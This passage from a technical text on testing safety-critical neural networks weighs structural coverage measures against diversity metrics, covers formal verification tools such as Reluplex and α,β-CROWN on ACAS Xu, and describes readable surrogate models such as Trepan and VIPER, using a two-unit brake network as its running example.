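Pei and colleagues supplied some of the first evidence on structural coverage, and it is more mixed than their conclusions suggest. Their tool, DeepXplore, uses gradients to change an ordinary input step by step, aiming both to make one of several similar networks disagree with the others and to activate a unit that no earlier test has. The other networks serve as a test oracle, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. In one case, a network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

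They ran the search on digit images with and without the second aim, three times each, from 2,000 starting images per run.

| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with | Disagreements found | Average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Rewarding coverage raised it by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about 12% overall. Pei and colleagues consider the reduction acceptable because the altered images were more diverse and because hundreds of disagreements can have the same cause. The second reason is fair, but they measure diversity by the average distance between an altered image and its starting image, and images can move far from their starting points and still reveal much the same thing.

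Ma and colleagues generated adversarial examples with four standard attacks and found that their coverage measures distinguished these from the original test data. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects. But they did not compare the adversarial examples with other new inputs that the networks classified correctly, which might have raised coverage just as much.

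Li, Ma and colleagues raised a similar objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout these regions, whereas natural inputs were sparse. An attack can therefore find wrong outputs almost anywhere, whether or not coverage guides it. Li, Ma and colleagues suspected that methods reporting many faults at high coverage found them because they searched for adversarial examples.

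Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether higher neuron coverage makes for better tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to existing attacks that rewards higher neuron coverage and compared the resulting sets of tests. Sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained inputs that looked less natural, and drove the network's outputs towards a few classes. Yan, Tao and colleagues, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), found that tests generated using coverage as a guide exposed fewer defects than plain gradient-based attacks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage was also only weakly related to a network's robustness.

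Sign-sign coverage, the measure that did best on the brake network, has also done badly in an experiment. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined it on VGG-16, an image-classification network, using the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The study compared the coverage of 200 test sets, each containing 1,000 images, with their shares of adversarial examples. The Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.54, meaning that sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer inputs that fooled the network. Five other structural measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation in the main study either.

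The result for sign-sign coverage comes from a small experiment with one network and one kind of attack. It may have arisen because an adversarial image is nearly a copy of an existing one, so a set with many of them is less varied. If so, high coverage indicated that the tests were varied, which is useful, but a tester who took it to mean that they were hard for the network would have been misled.

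Nearly all of these experiments, for and against, use adversarial examples as a substitute for faults. Sun and colleagues say that by "bugs" they mean adversarial examples. Engineers putting a network in a car may care more about natural failures, such as missing a pedestrian in unusual clothing, and a measure that is useless for finding one kind of failure could in principle help find the other.

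### Diversity measured from outside

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues addressed this gap in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2023), where they used natural images and counted faults differently. They grouped misclassified images by similarity and treated each group as one fault, so a hundred failures with the same apparent cause count once. This addresses Pei and colleagues' objection to counting raw failures.

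They compared coverage with the diversity of the test images on four datasets and five networks. The most successful measure, geometric diversity, doesn't use the internals of the network under test. A separate, already trained network turns each image into a list of features, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The diversity of the set depends on the volume that the arrows span:

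G = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of V is the feature vector of one image. For two vectors of length 1, G equals the squared sine of the angle between them. G is 0 for identical images, about 0.03 for images whose vectors are 10 degrees apart, and 1 for images whose vectors are at right angles.

Sets of images with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults. Geometric diversity was a far better indicator of fault detection than the coverage criteria and took less time to compute. A tester could therefore have chosen better tests without access to the network being tested. The method needs a second network whose features suit the task, which is easy to find for photographs but may be hard for readings from 30 airbag sensors.

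### Language models and newer measures

Researchers designed most coverage measures for networks that classify images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. These models are years old and much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, but their internals are open to inspection.

Their first experiment includes the comparison that Ma and colleagues left out. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. The adversarial version had a small change, such as one different letter in "medicine", that caused a wrong output. The noise version had a similar small change but left the output correct.

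Adding harmless noise raised coverage almost as much as adding adversarial texts did. On Llama 2, adversarial texts raised neuron boundary coverage from 45% to as much as 67.5%. For models of Llama 2's type, boundary coverage rose by an average of 22.1 percentage points with adversarial texts and 21.6 with noise. Averaged over all measures and types of model, the difference was about 0.3 points. It was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so it is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester recognize a set of tests that exposes errors.

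Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, and the measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. They also compared texts from one class with an even mixture of two classes, and the order was as expected in 30 of 33 cases. Pei and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in a digit-recognition network with 268 units. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

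These rankings are an easy test, because anyone can recognize a set of near-copies without looking inside the model. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews the work that introduced the method of ranking sets in an expected order and calls the method problematic.

The same review concludes that the main result of that work, a measure called NLC, doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion. For each layer, NLC adds up how strongly the outputs of the units vary, alone and together, across the tests. The review objects that this sum has no upper limit, so no value can count as 100%. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on language models, adding adversarial texts to the original ones lowered NLC on Llama 2 from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. Adding tests can't reduce how much of the model has been exercised, so NLC is measuring something other than coverage.

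### What the defenders of coverage can still claim

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) argues that structural measures are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because they resemble the established measures for ordinary software. That prediction may be correct, but the resemblance could also mislead assessors. An assessor used to 100% MC/DC in aircraft software might think 100% neuron coverage is a comparable achievement, even though two tests can be enough to reach it.

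A better argument for coverage is that it can guide a search even if the final percentage means little. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the coverage-guided versions of this process, the software kept a text for further changes if it increased coverage.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts among 10,000 | Extra time |
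|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 texts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three measures together added 456, or 29% more than random changes. Ren and colleagues think this is because each increase in coverage is a weak hint, but a search that follows thousands of them gradually moves towards inputs that cause errors. They also found a larger effect in translation and summarization, where the guided changes lowered the quality score of the models' output by 10.7%, compared with 7.1% for random ones. This took more than two hours of extra computation.

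The baseline in this experiment was random alteration, which does not use the model's internals. For networks that classify images, Yan, Tao and colleagues had already found that a gradient-based attack beats coverage guidance while requiring the same access to the model. DeepXplore provides similar evidence, since its gradient search found between 734 and 871 disagreements per run with the coverage objective turned off.

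Access to a network's internals therefore gives a tester useful white-box tests even without an understanding of them, but those tests come from the gradients. A tester can show an expert the darkened image on which a car steers into the guardrail without either of them knowing what any unit in the network does. Low coverage gives the tester some reason to suspect that the tests lack variety and to look for other kinds of input. An assessor has no comparable reason for confidence when coverage is high, because tests can exercise every unit and still miss a dangerous fault, even in a network with only two units.

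## How far can proof replace reading for a neural network?

Tests can reach 100% on coverage measures for the two-unit brake network and still miss its fault. Software that computes with the weights finds the fault. After an engineer repairs the network, the same software can prove that the requirement holds for every input.

As before, the component must brake whenever the closing speed *v* in metres per second is greater than the gap *x* in metres. The closing speed is at most 40 metres per second.

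```
a = max(0, v - x)      (unit A)
b = max(0, x - 30)     (unit B)
brake if a - b > 0
```

Once software fixes which ReLU units are on, the only operations left are additions and multiplications by constants. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning its inputs divide into regions and the output follows one linear formula in each.

| A | B | Region | a − b | Can the car fail to brake when it must? |
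|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | v ≤ x, x ≤ 30 | 0 | No, it need not brake here |
| Off | On | v ≤ x, x > 30 | 30 − x | No, it need not brake here |
| On | Off | v > x, x ≤ 30 | v − x | No, this is always positive |
| On | On | v > x, x > 30 | v − 2x + 30 | **Yes**, for example at (38, 40) |

For each row, a linear solver either finds a gap and a speed that satisfy all the conditions or shows that none exist. In the last row, it finds a violation. If an engineer changes the 30 in unit B to 40, both units can be on only if *x* > 40 and *v* > *x*, which is impossible because *v* is at most 40. All four cases are then safe, so the repaired network meets the requirement everywhere, and nobody had to work out what unit B represents.

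This method doesn't scale as it stands. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them can't occur, but the hardness results for networks still apply, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

### Splitting only when necessary

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoid most of the cases by postponing them. Their tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate numbers that may disagree for a while, and then repairs the disagreements. In simplified form, a search for a violation in the original brake network could go like this:

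1. The solver starts with x = 10, v = 12, and *a* and *b* both zero. The speed exceeds the gap and the car doesn't brake, as a violation requires. But unit A's sum is 2, so *a* should be 2.
2. The solver sets *a* to 2. The car would now brake, so the solver raises *b* to 2 as well.
3. Unit B's sum is 10 − 30 = −20, which doesn't fit an output of 2. The solver raises the gap to 32, which makes the sum 2.
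4. The speed is now below the gap. The solver raises it to 34, which brings unit A's sum back to 2.

The values now satisfy every constraint. At a gap of 32 metres and a closing speed of 34 m/s, the car doesn't brake, although a collision is 0.94 seconds away. The solver found this case without having to try any unit as "on" and then as "off".

If one unit needs repair too often (five times, in the published experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into one version with the unit on and another with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often determines whether other units are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the rest.

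### Bounding the units first

The leading tools now start with the ranges. The best known, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on every unit and splits only where the bounds are too loose. It won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The brake network is too simple to need this, so suppose a later version also sets the braking force on a scale from 0 to 10. It uses the difference d = v − x, which in this example lies between −10 and 20.

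```
p = max(0, d)
q = max(0, d - 10)
force = p - q
```

The force should never exceed 10.

1. **Ranges.** The output *p* lies between 0 and 20 and *q* between 0 and 10, so the force is at most 20 − 0 = 20. This bound is valid but too loose, because no value of *d* gives p = 20 and q = 0 together.
2. **Lines.** The software replaces each unit with a straight line that is safely above or below it. Here p ≤ ⅔(d + 10), and q ≥ α(d − 10) for any slope α between 0 and 1. The force is therefore at most ⅔(d + 10) − α(d − 10). With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is still 20, but with α = ⅔ the *d* cancels and the bound falls to 13.3. The software tunes such slopes with gradients.
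3. **Branching.** Since 13.3 is still above 10, the software splits on the first unit. If it is off, both outputs are zero. If it is on, then p = d, and α = 1 gives a force of at most d − (d − 10) = 10. Both branches meet the requirement, which completes the proof.

The "β" part of α,β-CROWN builds these splits into the bounds, and a graphics processor handles many branches at once. Branching makes a big difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competitor that searches for violations and computes bounds but never branches, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

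### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified avionics might not have enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes.

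Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that simulations can't rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

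Each of the ten properties applies to a range of inputs. The third, for example, covers a head-on approach in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at 960 feet per second or more. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in that range.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
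|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
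| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

A person had to interpret the violations, which required knowledge of collision avoidance but not of the weights. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was at fault. The violation of property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

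Nine years later, three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found violations in 47. That includes property 7 and the four networks on which Reluplex had timed out. (The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues left out, so the totals differ.)

Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice. None shows that two aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

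### What the tools can handle in 2026

The competition's networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems in the main track. Almost a third of these came from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, and it settled 91% of the problems outside that set. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe's Vibecheck came second with 92%. They built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

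The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Largest, in parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
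| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 but contain operations that are harder to bound, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign results should worry carmakers most, because the tool proved nothing about these networks and, for 36 of the 45 problems, found a slightly altered picture that the network misclassified.

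Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One network trained this way classified 84% of a set of small colour test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57% correctly, and the answer could be proved to stay correct for 35%.

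The competition also provides a rare comparison with black-box testing. SobolBox samples inputs and then searches from those that produce the most extreme outputs, without using the weights. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations, four more than SuperSimple, which searches with gradients. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs instead of five, SobolBox found only 203 of 662 violations, while SuperSimple found them all. The 20-second limit on each problem put SobolBox at a disadvantage there, but searching without gradients also gets harder as inputs are added.

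### When a proof is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer in the main track that the organizers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 incorrect answers, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, gave none.

These totals combine two kinds of error, and one is harder to catch than the other. If a tool wrongly reports a violation, an engineer can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that it behaves correctly. A false proof gives the engineer no input to run, so the organizers can catch it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer.

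A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The set excluded most problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have scored just as well, though ACT's result may still be a real advance. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

Rounding is another source of error. In the common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards don't guarantee correct results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a flawless proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a particular chip.

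Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other submitted a counterexample to it. The new rules require the input to lie exactly within the stated range. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that proved the property.

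One alternative is to verify the program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic configuration, CBMC answered 371 correctly but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 (18%). For now, most attempts to prove properties of the code itself will be inconclusive.

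### "No pedestrian is missed" is not a range of pixels

A proof needs a property written in terms of the inputs. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an aviation expert can describe a head-on approach in one line. For a camera network, as for a decision tree that works on pixels, no set of brightness ranges defines "pedestrian". Two photographs of pedestrians can differ in almost every pixel, and any ranges wide enough to include both also include every blend of the two and many pictures that show nobody.

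Defining a pedestrian by parts such as legs, torso, arms and head doesn't help because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, each part would need its own definition in pixels. *Generate and Verify* (2020) calls it impossible to specify correct pedestrian classification in a form that verification tools can use. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) met the same problem with an Audi network that uses camera images to calculate where a car should drive next.

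Researchers can prove something narrower. Most commonly, they take one photograph whose correct label is known and prove that the label stays the same under small changes to the pixels. Such a proof doesn't cover any other photograph. One set of 100 problems in the competition concerns a robot's camera that moves by tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of them.

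Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes including a simulator in the proof, so that "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws when its settings specify one. One of the competition's problem sets uses this approach and resembles the brake example. A trained generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools check whether the estimate is close enough. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding violations in 12. An engineer can look at the picture that led to each violation.

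*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses another trained network as part of the specification. A property could then require a car to brake if the specification network detects a pedestrian. The paper suggests that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks.

A proof that relies on a generator or a specification network is only as good as that component. If a generator never produces images of people in wheelchairs, the proof doesn't cover them, and nobody can find the omission by reading the generator's weights. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), verification still generally works only for perception networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model.

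### Measured inputs and camera images

For networks with a few measured inputs, Wachenfeld and Winner's claim is wrong as a statement about testing. Nobody can understand an ACAS Xu network by reading its 300 units, but software has analyzed the network's internals and determined whether each of the ten properties holds for all inputs in the stated ranges. A reviewer reading a small decision tree could hardly do better, except by noticing a problem that nobody had thought to write down.

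Their ranking of models also looks doubtful for such components. The sentence classifiers have 128 hidden units and 30 inputs, like the airbag data. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems in at most 20 seconds each, whereas Veritas found the exact maximum in only a quarter of the Higgs problems with 100 trees. The two tasks differ, and the sentence problems cover narrow ranges around variants of one sentence, while "never fire in a mild crash" covers a wide range. Still, an engineer who wants proofs might be better off with a small network than a large forest.

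For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the claim largely holds in practice, mainly because nobody can state the requirement in terms of the inputs. A ten-leaf decision tree that worked on pixels would have the same problem, so the model's interpretability is not the main reason.

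## Can an unreadable model be turned into a readable one?

Reviewers who could read a neural network might notice faults that no written requirement covers, so researchers have tried to make networks readable. Some train a decision tree to imitate the network, some build a model from parts small enough to plot, and others study what the network's own units do. How much this helps a tester depends on whether the model people read is the one that is deployed.

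### Training a tree to imitate a network

A surrogate model is a readable model trained to imitate another model. Its fidelity is how often the two give the same output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that researchers measure fidelity like accuracy, but use the original model's output in place of the correct answer. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore copies the original model's mistakes too.

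Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes an algorithm called Trepan that grows such a tree:

1. Trepan runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's outputs.
2. It starts with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. It picks the leaf where another check could improve the imitation most. The score of a leaf is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network differ.
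4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, Trepan makes up more inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to it, and runs the network on them.
5. It chooses the check that best separates the network's different outputs, and adds a new leaf for each result.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the tree reaches a size limit or each leaf almost certainly covers only one output.

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, which matches the network on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, which matches it on 70%. The scores are 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so Trepan expands the second leaf first.

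Trepan only needs to run the network, not read its weights, so it works just as well on a random forest or a group of networks, and a tester with black-box access can use it. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary tree-growing algorithms, which have fewer examples for each decision further down the tree. In Craven's experiments, Trepan based each decision on at least 10,000 inputs, even though one dataset covered only 303 heart patients.

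The checks can combine several conditions. For example, an airbag tree might check whether at least two of three conditions hold: strong deceleration, high bumper pressure and a loud impact. This reduces the number of checks but makes each one harder to read.

The table shows Craven's average results for six tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Checks in the tree | Conditions in those checks | Fidelity |
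|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 94.1% |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 267 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 96.0% |
| Placing stress in English words | 2,342 | 26.2 | 68.8 | 91.0% |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 2,277 | 11.7 | 105.5 | 89.1% |
| Diagnosing telephone faults (20 networks together) | 10,839 | 9.5 | 26.3 | 89.3% |
| Predicting politicians' parties from their votes | 673 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 96.8% |

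The promoter tree has about 12 checks, but each contains an average of nine conditions that the reader has to count. Craven judged how comprehensible a tree is by its size and did not ask people to read the trees. Guidotti and colleagues found that later work also used size instead of testing readers, and none of the papers they reviewed measured how long people need to understand an explanation.

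Craven also tried Trepan on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single check matched the network's prediction of "up" or "down" almost 80% of the time, but adding up to 30 more checks hardly improved the match. Craven attributes this to the many network predictions that were close to zero, which made the output switch between "up" and "down" too often for a small tree to match. The tree matched the network more often where the network predicted a large change, and simulated trading with either model earned a similar profit.

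The disagreements therefore cost little money, but they could matter far more in an airbag. They would probably occur mostly in crashes of borderline severity, where testers most want to know what the component does. Trepan also generates inputs that resemble the training data, because Craven doubted that a small tree could match a network everywhere. The tree may imitate the network least accurately in the rare situations for which a tester has the fewest recordings.

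### A flawless surrogate of a faulty network

Even a very high fidelity can hide a dangerous fault. The two-unit brake network from the earlier examples fails to brake in a triangle of inputs with (gap, speed) corners at (30, 30), (35, 40) and (40, 40). Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate and gets a tree with a single check:

```
if v > x:   brake
else:       do not brake
```

This tree meets the requirement for every input, and checking each leaf proves it. The faulty triangle has an area of 25, and the whole input space has an area of 95 × 40 = 3,800, so the tree and the network give the same output for 99.3% of inputs. But if the manufacturer installs the network, the car still won't brake at a gap of 38 metres and a closing speed of 40 m/s.

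If a surrogate meets a requirement on every input, the network can violate that requirement only where the two differ. Fidelity therefore limits how common violations can be, provided that testers measured it on the same mix of situations that the network will face in use. At Trepan's best average fidelity of 96.8%, the network could still violate the requirement in up to 3.2% of cases, and the tree doesn't show which ones.

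Software could prove that the readable model and the original network always give the same output. But that would require formally verifying the network, and an engineer who can do that might as well verify the requirement on the network directly.

A surrogate can still supply useful test cases. If the tree violates the requirement on some input, the tester can run the network on the same input to find out whether it does too. The result is valid for the network even if the tree imitates it poorly, because the tester has run the network itself. Durelli and colleagues similarly use the path to each leaf of a tree to generate tests for other models.

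### Installing the tree instead of the network

The gap disappears if the manufacturer installs the tree and uses the network only as a teacher. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), take this approach with an algorithm called VIPER. It imitates networks that have learned by trial and error to choose actions, for example in a video game. In simplified form, it works as follows:

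1. VIPER records situations in which the network plays the game, along with the network's actions, and trains a tree on them.
2. It lets the tree play and records the situations that come up.
3. It looks up what the network would have done in each of these situations and adds the answers to the training data.
4. It trains a new tree, repeats the process many times, and keeps the tree that performs best.

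Letting the tree play is important because a tree that makes small mistakes soon reaches situations the network would have avoided. Recordings of the network alone therefore contain no examples of how to recover from those situations.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would be costly. It uses the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The weight of a situation is the difference between the best and worst actions:

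w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If a ball is far from the player's paddle and the estimates for moving left, moving right and staying put are 10, 9.9 and 10, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to get past the paddle and the estimates are 10, 0 and 2, the weight is 10, so this situation counts a hundred times as much. Trepan is designed to match the network as often as possible, whereas VIPER allows disagreements that make little difference to the score.

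Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on a simplified version of Pong in which the paddle has to keep a ball from leaving the arena. The network had 600 units and the tree only 31 nodes. They wanted to prove that the ball never leaves, which depends on both the tree and the ball's motion. Both are piecewise linear, so they could write the problem as one formula for Z3, an SMT solver. The formula is true if a ball that starts in a certain region of the game is back in that region after a fixed time. If so, the ball will also be back there after every later period of the same length.

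Z3 took less than five seconds and found an error that occurred when the ball started on the right. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree. The finished proof covers more than the ACAS Xu proofs, which leave out how the aircraft move.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree that plays a variant of Atari Pong is robust, and that another is stable when balancing a pole on a moving cart. In all three cases, the tree performed as well as the network it had learned from. The Atari variant describes the state of the game in symbols, so these results don't solve the problem of writing requirements for camera images.

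VIPER's trees are useful mainly because software can analyse them easily. The proof didn't require anyone to read the tree's 31 nodes, although an engineer could probably review a tree of that size.

Craven's results suggest why a manufacturer might train a network first even if it plans to install a tree. On five of the six tasks, Trepan's trees were more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms grew directly from the data. For heart disease, Trepan's trees were right for 83.2% of patients, compared with 74.6% and 76.2% for the others, though all the trees were less accurate than the networks.

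### Writing a network out as an exact tree

A tree can also match a ReLU network perfectly. Aytekin pointed out in 2022 that every neural network is equivalent to some decision tree. For a ReLU network, each check asks whether a unit is on or off, and the answers determine which linear formula gives the output. The brake network looks like this as a tree:

```
if v > x:                        (unit A is on)
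    if x > 30:                   (unit B is on)
        if v - 2x + 30 > 0:      brake
        else:                    do not brake
    else:                        brake
else:                            do not brake
```

The fault is now easy to see. The first "do not brake" leaf lies under the condition v > x, which is exactly when the component must brake. The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, so the network has the same fault.

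The method is hopeless for larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so a path through its tree can have 300 checks, each of which compares a weighted sum of five inputs with a threshold. With *d* inputs, a first layer of *n* units can divide the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. For 50 units and five inputs, this is 2,369,936. A reviewer who spent one minute on each region would need four and a half years without sleep, and the network has five more layers that can divide those regions further.

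Calling a model a tree doesn't make it readable, and Wachenfeld and Winner's claim covers only small trees.

### Building a model from parts that people can plot

Nusser and colleagues build a model from submodels small enough to plot, so it needs no translation. The model sorts inputs into two classes, and engineers first decide which class it must never misclassify. For an airbag, they might choose "do not fire" as this preferred class if an unwanted deployment is the worse mistake.

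1. The algorithm trains submodels on different pairs of inputs. It keeps the one with the fewest errors, provided that the submodel gets every training example of the preferred class right.
2. It sets aside all the examples that this submodel assigns to "fire".
3. It trains the next submodel on the remaining examples, and continues until another submodel no longer helps.

The airbag fires if at least one submodel outputs "fire". No submodel outputs "fire" for a training example labelled "do not fire", so the airbag doesn't fire for any of these examples. Adding another submodel can't change that as long as the new one doesn't output "fire" for any of them either.

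Nusser and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset called Cubes, which has three inputs. Class 0 has 100 examples scattered around the point (0, 0, 0). Class 1 has 150 examples in three clusters around (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). They chose Class 0 as the preferred class and, in training, weighted errors on it ten times as heavily as errors on Class 1.

The first submodel uses inputs 1 and 2 and misses 53 examples of Class 1. Most of these probably belong to the cluster around (0, 0, 1), which overlaps Class 0 when only the first two inputs are plotted. The second submodel uses inputs 2 and 3, which separate that cluster from Class 0. Together, the two submodels miss only four examples of Class 1 and classify all of Class 0 correctly.

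The choice of preferred class can make a problem impossible to solve in this way. If Class 1 is the preferred class, every submodel has to get all three of its clusters right, but in each two-dimensional plot one of them lies on top of Class 0. Nusser and colleagues solved this by having a small network construct a fourth input from the second and third:

x₄ = tanh(w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + c)

The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and training sets the weights and the constant *c*. A single submodel that uses x₁ and x₄ classifies every Class 1 example correctly and misclassifies four Class 0 examples. An expert can still plot both steps, but has to keep one plot in mind while reading the other.

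This design has an advantage over a random forest, where a fault in one tree may or may not cause a fault in the whole model. The airbag can fire wrongly only if some submodel outputs "fire" by itself. An expert can approve the submodels one at a time, and if none of the plots shows "fire" where it shouldn't, the airbag never fires there. Models that add up their parts, such as Kumar's explainable boosting machine, are harder to check because several curves that look harmless can add up to a wrong prediction.

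The advantage applies only to unwanted firing. To show that the airbag fires in every severe crash, the expert has to consider all the submodels together, since each may cover different crashes. The algorithm also protects the preferred class only on the training examples. A new mild crash could fall into a region where one submodel outputs "fire", so Nusser and colleagues want an expert to look at the plots.

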